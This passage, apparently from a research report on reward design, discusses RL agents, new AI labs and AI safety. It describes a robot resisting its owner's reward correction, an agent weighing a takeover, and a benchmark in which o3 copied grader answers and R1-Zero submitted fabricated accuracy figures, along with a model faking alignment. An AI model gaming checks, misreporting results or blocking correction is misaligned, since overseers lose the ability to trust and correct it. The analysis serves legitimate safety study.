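The caps remove the advantage of the paint shaker and the drugs, but forced exercise still scores highest. If the designer also stopped rewarding heart rates below 66, forced exercise would score 2.40 and the gym 2.08, because a coerced user meets the targets more reliably than a free one. A present-day health app couldn't force anyone to do anything, but the example is about an agent that can act widely in the world and predict how people will respond.

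Silver and Sutton propose to solve this partly through user feedback. Users report how satisfied they are, and their reports adjust how the reward network combines its measurements. The agent learns to pursue the measured signals, while the network searches for a combination of them that pleases the user. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver applies this to the old example of an AI that covers the world in paperclips. He says the system would change its reward and stop once the paperclips began to distress people. He adds that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that the idea needs an enormous amount of research.

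Byrnes compares the set of possible reward functions to a 100-dimensional snake pit. If every combination of heart rate, profit, "likes" and other signals would make a powerful agent dangerous, it doesn't help to choose among them skilfully. Adding user satisfaction as another signal gives the agent a reason to force or manipulate the user into reporting it. (Byrnes notes that the proposal is vague and that he may have misread how the two levels fit together.)

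His objection depends on the agent being powerful enough to control the feedback. With a weaker agent, the method could work well. If the exercise plan is too hard, the user complains, the weights change and the next plan is easier. Silver and Sutton still need a reward function that remains safe when the agent can influence both the measurements and the complaints.

They also give up the safeguard of having people review plans in advance. A person who reviewed the plans in the table would reject the paint shaker at once. Silver and Sutton aim for effective strategies that people don't understand. Byrnes points out that Silver's colleagues at DeepMind who worked on a method called MONA treated such strategies as a danger. Advance review also blocks some brilliant plans, and nobody has found a general way to block only the harmful ones.

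Silver also argued to WIRED in 2026 that developers can put agents in a simulation and observe how they treat others. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, describes the agent his new company plans to build as having "No pre-training. No imitation." This makes his argument somewhat stronger, because an agent that has never read about safety tests has less reason to fake good behavior.

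Good behaviour in the simulation might still not carry over to people. Byrnes warns in the discussion under his *Reward Function Design* (2025) that an AI could feel compassion for other AIs but be indifferent to humans. Simulated neighbours may also be able to retaliate, in which case even a selfish agent would benefit from cooperating. Developers would need to test what the agent does when it can harm a neighbour without consequences for itself, and then show that the result applies to humans.

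### Would the agent let people change its reward?

Silver and Sutton's proposal requires that people can keep correcting the agent's reward function. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues studied when an agent would have an incentive to interfere with these corrections.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for each cup of coffee it makes, but it can rewrite its reward function to give 100 for doing nothing. If it ranks plans by the rewards it expects to receive, rewriting the function ranks higher than making coffee. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that instead judges imagined futures by its current reward function. A robot designed this way has no reason to tamper with the function, because it would make no coffee afterward and its current function scores that future at zero.

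However, the same agent may resist a legitimate correction. Suppose the robot makes ten cups of coffee a day, and its owner plans to switch it to tea tomorrow. Blocking the switch would take as long as making one cup. Whether the robot blocks the switch depends on what it assumes about its own future behaviour.

| What the robot assumes | Score if it allows the switch | Score if it blocks the switch |
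|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow it will follow whatever reward function it then has | 10 | 19 |
| Tomorrow it will still make coffee, whatever happens to its reward function | 20 | 19 |

The first robot correctly predicts that it will make tea after the switch. Its current reward function gives no reward for tea, so it blocks its owner. The second robot ignores how the switch will affect its later behaviour, so it has no reason to prevent the switch. The second design is easier to correct, but it relies on the agent planning with a false assumption about itself. In the fitness example, an agent of the first kind would have a reason to prevent a complaint that would make its reward network assign reward to comfort.

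Neither version stops the agent from feeding false information to an unchanged reward function. Putting the pedometer on a paint shaker does this, since the function still rewards steps and the pedometer still records them. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on its raw observations. An agent that knows the pedometer is on a paint shaker would then get no credit for the steps. To build this, designers would have to find the belief "the user is walking" inside a learned world model, and keep finding it as the model changes.

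### Rewarding thoughts as well as behaviour

Byrnes also wants rewards that depend on what happens inside the agent. He calls the usual kind of reward function "behaviourist" because it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. With such a function, the agent in Section 7 gained an average of 0.5 per lie when people detected only 10% of its lies.

Suppose a detector reads the agent's plans and subtracts 2 from its reward whenever it detects an intention to deceive. If it detects 80% of deceptive plans, each lie reduces the reward by another 1.6 on average, and lying no longer increases the agent's expected reward even if people remain easy to fool. RL researchers already use one kind of reward that depends on an agent's internal state, a curiosity bonus that the agent receives for encountering something new to it.

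Byrnes bases the idea on human social instincts. You can feel bad about a faraway friend's suffering just from thinking about it. He explains the mechanism using the example of a spider. Evolution could build a circuit that reacts to the sight of a spider, but not one that directly detects a spider behind you. If only the sight were unpleasant, you would soon learn to feel better by closing your eyes. Byrnes thinks a learned predictor solves this problem by producing a real penalty when your thoughts resemble those you have when you see a spider.

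A robot might have a simple detector for a person crying in front of its camera, and a second network that learns which states of the world model accompany the crying. The second network would learn only while a person was in view, but it would issue penalties at all times. If the robot considered a plan that would leave someone hurt in another room, it would receive the penalty even though it saw and heard nothing. Without the pause in learning, the robot would learn from many quiet moments that people out of sight don't count.

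Choosing when to pause the agent's value learning is hard. If its values keep adjusting to its reward, the agent learns to exploit every error in the reward function. If they stop adjusting too early, they may not suit situations the agent meets later. Byrnes thinks stopping all such learning after a fixed time would be too crude, and says he has no elegant solution. The agent may also learn to avoid the penalty by thinking in ways the detector doesn't recognise, much as people who benefit from cruelty sometimes learn not to think about their victims.

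Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) calls for many more researchers to work on these questions. The reward function is a tiny part of an agent's code but greatly affects what the agent learns to do. If a programmer swapped AlphaZero's rewards for winning and losing, training would produce an agent that was very good at losing. Yet Byrnes estimates that a 300-page RL textbook spends only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be. His own proposal is still a set of hypotheses about the brain, which he says need much more experimental data. Nobody has turned them into a reward function and tested it on a capable agent.

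A reader of *Reward Function Design* proposed making the agent cautious instead of good. Suppose it values an amount w of whatever it wants at

1 − e^(−αw)

where α sets how strongly it avoids risk. With α = 1, a guaranteed payment of 5 is worth 0.993. A takeover that would bring unlimited wealth is worth at most 1, so with a 90% chance of success and nothing otherwise it is worth 0.9. The agent takes the payment. The reader argued that this would work even if people didn't know what the agent wanted, because they could pay it in money.

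The agent would choose the takeover if it became almost certain of success. At a 99.9% chance, the takeover is worth 0.999, which is more than the payment. Designers would also have to make sure that training produced an agent with these preferences. In the same discussion, Byrnes distinguishes a description of what an agent should want from a reward function, which has to be executable code. Even with a good formula, the programmer still has to work out which variables in a learned world model represent a person or a shutdown switch.

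## Are agents without language training coming, and are language models becoming like them?

Since late 2025, Silver, LeCun and Sutton have each started a company to build AI that learns mainly from something other than human text. All three want agents that predict the results of their actions. If these agents became capable enough, the problems with rewards, world models and guardrails described in earlier sections would apply to them. Language models may be becoming more like these agents, because developers keep adding RL to what the models learned from people.

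### What the three companies have shown

Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. He wants to build a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* reports that he told WIRED human data is like a fossil fuel that gave AI an incredible shortcut, while systems that learn for themselves are like a renewable fuel.

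Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that investors put $1.1 billion into the company in April, at a valuation of $5 billion. This was Europe's largest ever seed round (a startup's first major investment). The company confirmed that it had hired the six new cofounders. Three of them worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at StarCraft II.

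Ineffable's funding and hires are not evidence of what its agents can do, so the case for its approach still rests on earlier programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero, which learned games with a clear score. AlphaStar is a weaker precedent because DeepMind first trained it to imitate recorded human games.

AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). It hopes to sell world models for factories, robots, wearable devices and healthcare. But its cofounder Michael Rabbat says it is still researching and building, and it has not made any product plans or timetable public, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, which cites TechCrunch.

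The nearest thing to a result is *LeWorldModel* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote but which may not be AMI's own work. It addresses a basic problem in models that, like V-JEPA 2, predict an encoded version of the future. If the encoder turns every image into the same row of zeros, the model predicts the next code perfectly but has learned nothing. Earlier methods needed tricks to prevent this collapse. *LeWorldModel* trains the whole system stably from raw pixels, with only 15 million parameters, and plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on much larger networks. A speed-up that large would cut V-JEPA 2-AC's 16 seconds per action to a third of a second. It would also let a planner examine many more plans in the same time, including plans that exploit errors. Tech Times reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May show that current models of this kind are still brittle.

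Sutton founded Oak Lab, the newest of the three, in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. The lab hopes to one day build an agent with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). Today's language models, by contrast, mostly stay fixed after training.

Its first research post does report a result, which The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) summarises. Suppose a robot uses the presence of a mop bucket and the colour of a visitor's shirt to predict whether a floor will be slippery. After a wrong prediction, the standard training method adjusts the weights on both inputs, so the robot keeps learning false associations with shirt colour. Sutton's older algorithm, IDBD, gives each weight its own step size. The step size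 grows if corrections to the weight keep going in the same direction, as they might for the bucket, and shrinks if they keep cancelling out, as they might for the shirt, so the robot learns to ignore shirts. Sutton and Javed extended this to neural networks, and in their tests the new version learned the real pattern while the standard method fitted the noise. This is a useful improvement in learning, but still far from an agent that plans.

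*The Oak Architecture* describes a possible design for the agent, a world-model planner in which every part learns continually. The agent builds its own abstractions. For example, it might construct the feature "the door is open", then set itself the subtask of opening the door. A designer would have to check that the agent pursues these subtasks only when they serve its main goal. The agent in Section 7 was rewarded only for opening chests, but it learned to collect keys it couldn't use, even though it wasn't designed to invent subtasks.

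| Company | Reported funding | Plans for human data | Shown so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | no pretraining and no imitation | aims and hires |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | sensor recordings; human data not ruled out | research on small world models by LeCun and others |
| Oak Lab | none in these reports | agents learn from their own experience | a learning rule that separates patterns from noise |

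Ineffable has the clearest plan to avoid human data, although The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* says only that the company's systems won't train "primarily" on internet text. Oak Lab's plan is nearly as clear. Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* gives the lab's goal as agents that learn from their own experience "rather than from us", and the lab's founders call synthetic data "a big mistake".

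AMI Labs promises models of real-world sensor data, which could well include video of people. An AMI planner might therefore resemble Byrnes's observer in the ice-cream queue, who learns a lot about people without picking up their habits.

Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. If they are right, a world model will always be wrong somewhere, and a planner will always have errors to exploit. Continual learning would correct some of these errors, but only after the agent had encountered them. The hypothesis also counts against Silver's idea of judging agents by how they behave in a simulation, since the simulation would leave out most of the world. Oak Lab's methods learn from each moment without storing it, so unless somebody kept separate records, there would be no training data to search when an agent learned a bad habit.

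### A prediction with two branches

If Byrnes is right about language models, it may not matter much whether these companies succeed. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he predicts one of two outcomes. In the first, which he expects, language models continue to get most of their abilities from imitation, as he thinks they do now. They never get far beyond what people have written, and somebody eventually builds superintelligence from a different kind of AI that relies on consequentialist planning. In the second, somebody finds a way to take language models far beyond human writing, which he thinks requires the full power of consequentialist planning. He thinks the resulting superintelligence would be ruthless by default in both cases.

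He uses the sealed box from Section 1 to argue that imitation alone can't go far enough. Humans invented writing, science and a $100 trillion economy without training data from outside. Suppose we put millions of language models in a box with a virtual world, wait the equivalent of thousands of years, and open it. What would the box have to contain for us to find comparable progress?

The models could keep textbooks on their new sciences in the context window, the text a model can process at one time. Byrnes doubts that this would work, because models struggle with large amounts of new, interconnected material that isn't in their weights. In an early 2026 interview with Liron, host of the show Doom Debates, he conceded that a model close to a new mathematical concept might find it, but he didn't think it could then spend months building on the concept using only its context window.

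So the box probably needs a way to update the weights, and something has to decide which ideas to keep. Suppose the models keep whatever seems right, 5% of those ideas are wrong, and each new idea depends on one from the previous generation. After 50 generations, only about 8% of the new ideas would be correct and depend only on correct ideas. This calculation uses the same formula as LeCun's argument about tokens in Section 9 and has the same weakness, because the models could repair old mistakes. But to repair them, the models would have to test ideas by their results, which is what Byrnes says the box needs.

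He also argues that this selection would gradually replace what the models learned from people. If it replaced 1% of their habits each year, 90% of the original habits would be left after ten years and less than 1% after 500. (The rate is invented, and the real one could be far lower for habits that nothing in the box selects against.)

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that selecting ideas by results leads to ruthlessness. Mathematicians keep the proofs that work and discard the others, and this doesn't make them ruthless. Byrnes attributes human decency to social instincts, which a language model lacks. One of his readers asked whether a model could learn by imitation how people invent things, including the restraint they show. The reader imagined a box of clever adults who can't remember anything for more than an hour. With obsessive note-taking and a lot of extra effort, they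 might still invent almost anything, and they would keep their social instincts.

Byrnes replied that language models imitate what people understand at a given time, rather than how they learn. Suppose 1,000 people keep diaries while they spend a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. A model trained on the diaries can imitate one of them, Joe, on the first day and a month later, including his misunderstandings. Byrnes claims that the model would not learn how Joe made that progress, at least not well enough to imitate someone learning a subject that is absent from the training data. Researchers could test this claim, for example by training a model on learners' diaries from many subjects and measuring how well it teaches itself a subject they left out.

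### Can language models make discoveries?

Rich Sutton argued in June that generative AI can imitate but can't evaluate its own output, and so can't make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. AlphaProof, which Folha de Pernambuco lists among Silver's projects at Google DeepMind, is a partial answer to this argument. It combines a language model with Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and it reached medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

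A language model combined with RL and a proof checker carries out the variation, evaluation and selection that Sutton says discovery needs, even if the checker does the evaluating. AlphaProof learned by RL from the results of checking its proofs in Lean, so the checker shaped what the system tried as well as confirming the results. The Olympiad problems it solved had known answers, but Christiano and Wiblin (Section 8) now describe AI as having already automated mathematics.

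Language models' success in mathematics is less of a problem for Byrnes's argument. He told Liron that models solve new Olympiad problems partly because they have seen tens of thousands of old ones, which rely on a limited number of techniques. He also accepts in his essay that models can go a step beyond existing human work, but he expects them to struggle more as a task gets further from anything people have written. He guesses that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and never put it online, Claude Code would be worse at using it than he would. Liron objected that every proof, however original, uses the same small set of logical steps, so a model that has learned to reason may not need to have seen a similar one.

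Asking a model to invent a method that works would test this disagreement better than giving it a contest problem. Suppose researchers ask a model to devise an AI training method as good as a recent one that humans developed and the model has never seen. If the human method raises a score by 20 points and the model's method raises it by 5, the model has recovered a quarter of the gain.

The share might be low because training a network to test an idea takes much longer than checking a line of a proof, so the model can try fewer ideas. The model might also have poor judgement about which ideas to try, which would fit Byrnes's view. Researchers could separate these explanations by letting the model run more experiments and measuring how much the share rises.

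Neither kind of task comes close to the box, because the model starts from everything people have published and doesn't have to build on its own discoveries for centuries. Byrnes admitted in the interview that if he had been forced to guess earlier, the abilities of today's language models would have surprised him. This hasn't changed his prediction, which is hard to refute because it puts language models on the first branch if they stay close to human work and on the second if they go far beyond it. A language model would have to go far beyond human knowledge and still behave decently to prove him wrong. The behaviour of models that have had a lot of RL is therefore the most useful evidence available now.

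### Does RL teach language models to cheat?

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested how often 13 language models cheat on tasks they could do honestly, such as cleaning data, searching logs or speeding up a program. Each model worked in a closed environment with a command line and Python. The instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. A separate program recomputed the answers and searched the record of each run for six kinds of exploit.

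In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a large log file, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. It looked around the folder, found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader, and copied them in two steps. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small model and report its accuracy. It read the script that checked submissions, found that the script never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file and made-up accuracy figures.

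The most informative comparison is between two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1-Zero, which have the same architecture and pretraining. V3's further training was mostly supervised fine-tuning, while R1-Zero was trained with RL directly from the base model. V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with a similar gap in all four families of tasks.

This is good evidence that a training process dominated by RL can produce a model that cheats much more than another model trained from the same human text. It doesn't show that RL alone was responsible, because R1-Zero also missed the fine-tuning on good examples that V3 received. Thaman calls the comparison observational for this reason. A cleaner experiment would give V3 the same RL as R1-Zero and test it again. If V3 still rarely cheated, the missing fine-tuning would explain most of the gap.

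The other models suggest that RL doesn't have to have this effect.

| Model | Tasks solved | Cheating, standard tasks | Cheating, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| OpenAI o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
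| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, so ability doesn't explain why one cheated and the other didn't. Both were trained with RL. In Thaman's classification, RL dominated o3's later training, while for the Claude 4.5 models it was one part of a broader process aimed at safety and helpfulness. Within each of the four companies tested, the models that relied more on RL for reasoning cheated more. But these models differ in other ways, and companies don't publish enough about their training to separate the causes.

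The last column is less reassuring, because every model cheated more often on the harder tasks. These had the same opportunities to cheat but needed more honest work, typically 23 steps instead of 12. The increase for each of the two Claude models is too small to be reliable on its own, but the pattern across all 13 models is clear. It looks like what a planner would do, since a shortcut is worth more when the honest route is longer. But tired people also cut corners on long tasks, and in 72% of the cheating episodes where a model's reasoning was visible, the model gave a reason for cheating, often an ordinary one like a lack of time. Some of the cheating may therefore be imitation of human behavior, with RL making it more frequent.

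Thaman changed the environment by hiding the grader's files and checking each step properly. Cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models solved almost as many tasks as before. Such changes make cheating harder but don't necessarily make a model less likely to cheat when it can.

Models from the same company can cheat at very different rates. On the standard tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cheated in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 4.6%. OpenAI's models ranged from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, with o3-mini at 7.1% and o4-mini at 8.4%.

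Claude Opus 4.5 solved more tasks than any other model and never cheated on the standard tasks, which suggests that RL doesn't make cheating unavoidable. The gap between Google's two models also shows that a company's general approach doesn't by itself determine how much its models cheat. But we can't work out from these differences how much of the cheating comes from RL, because nobody outside the companies knows how much RL each model had or what rewards it used. A low rate could come from better-designed rewards, penalties for cheating, or a model that recognises tests and behaves well during them. These explanations lead to very different predictions about what the model does when nobody is testing it.

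RL can also damage a language model's behaviour in a way that wouldn't affect MuZero. Thaman cites a study by Anthropic in which a model learned to hack its rewards during RL on programming tasks. In some tests it then misbehaved in other ways too, such as sabotaging work or pretending to be aligned. This resembles the emergent misalignment in Section 3. If the persona account given there is right, RL has selected a worse character from human text rather than moving the model away from it.

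### Can a decent character survive more RL?

Liron is a pessimist about AI, but using Anthropic's coding agent made him slightly less so. He had expected that an AI given even a simple task would try to "hardcore optimize the universe". Instead, he says, agents have become very capable and "they're still so friendly and submissive", though he doesn't expect this to last forever.

The reader who imagined the forgetful adults put the optimists' case more generally, saying that language models with more RL might become "consequentialists that have human-like goals" because they started from imitation. The reader personally thought that developers would probably make such models ruthless by accident unless they knew what they were doing or were very lucky.

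Some experimental evidence supports the optimists. In Section 8, the benefit of training Claude on its constitution lasted through later RL, although that RL was designed to make the model harmless. The Claude 4.5 models' results in the benchmark also show that a model can be trained with RL and rarely cheat. Nobody has shown how well a good character lasts as RL on other goals increases tenfold or a hundredfold. Researchers could test this by giving copies of one model increasing amounts of the same RL, keeping the rewards imperfect, and testing each copy in situations unrelated to the training.

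Byrnes's case for the importance of pretraining has a similar gap. His essay cites several 2025 papers that play down the role of RLVR, but a reader pointed out that RL makes up a growing part of training, so earlier findings may not hold for long. Today's models mostly behave decently. This counts against Byrnes's prediction if pretraining matters less than he thinks, because the models are then further along his second branch than he believes. If pretraining matters as much as he thinks, their behaviour is weak evidence about what heavy RL would do.

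### How much can today's models tell us about later ones?

Byrnes told Liron that Claude's niceness "is not evidence one way or the other" about more powerful future AI. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, an essay from December 2023, argues for a similar view in more detail. People worry about AI that can secretly plan to change the world, as humans can. The essay argues that if language models can't do this, they are safe, but "the same limit" will keep them from ever being as capable as people, and companies are working hard to remove it.

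The main worry in the essay is that nobody will notice when this happens. A developer might correctly conclude that language models are safe, then make a small change that removes a limitation. Because she still thinks of the result as a language model, she might not check whether her reasons for calling it safe still apply. RLVR could be such a change, since it arrived as one more training stage for models that people already thought they understood.

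The essay's prediction that language models would not do anything really interesting, such as inventing whole new fields of science, now looks wrong. Within a year of the essay, AlphaProof reached medal standard at the Olympiad, which is interesting even though it isn't the same as inventing a field. Either the limit on ability was higher than the essay assumed, or RL has already begun to remove it.

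One reader at the time called the essay's "nearly no data" an overstatement, because researchers can deliberately train a model to have a dangerous property, and studying it teaches them more than watching a normal chatbot behave well. The essay's author conceded that the title might not be accurate. The same reader thought that a language model might become powerful while still having to write its plans down, which would let people read them. He gave this a probability of about 15% for models able to automate research, and another reader thought it much more likely. Models have since learned to do more without writing. GPT-6 Astra can solve hard mathematics problems with no written working (Section 8), which makes this outcome look less likely.

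Byrnes's claim is more convincing for Ineffable's agents than for language models trained with more RL. Ineffable's agents would not have learned from human text, so Claude's good behavior gives no reason to expect the same from them. A language model with ten times as much RL would still share its pretraining with Claude, and probably much of its later training too. Results from today's models should apply to it at least in part, and researchers can repeat the tests as RL increases to see when those results stop holding.
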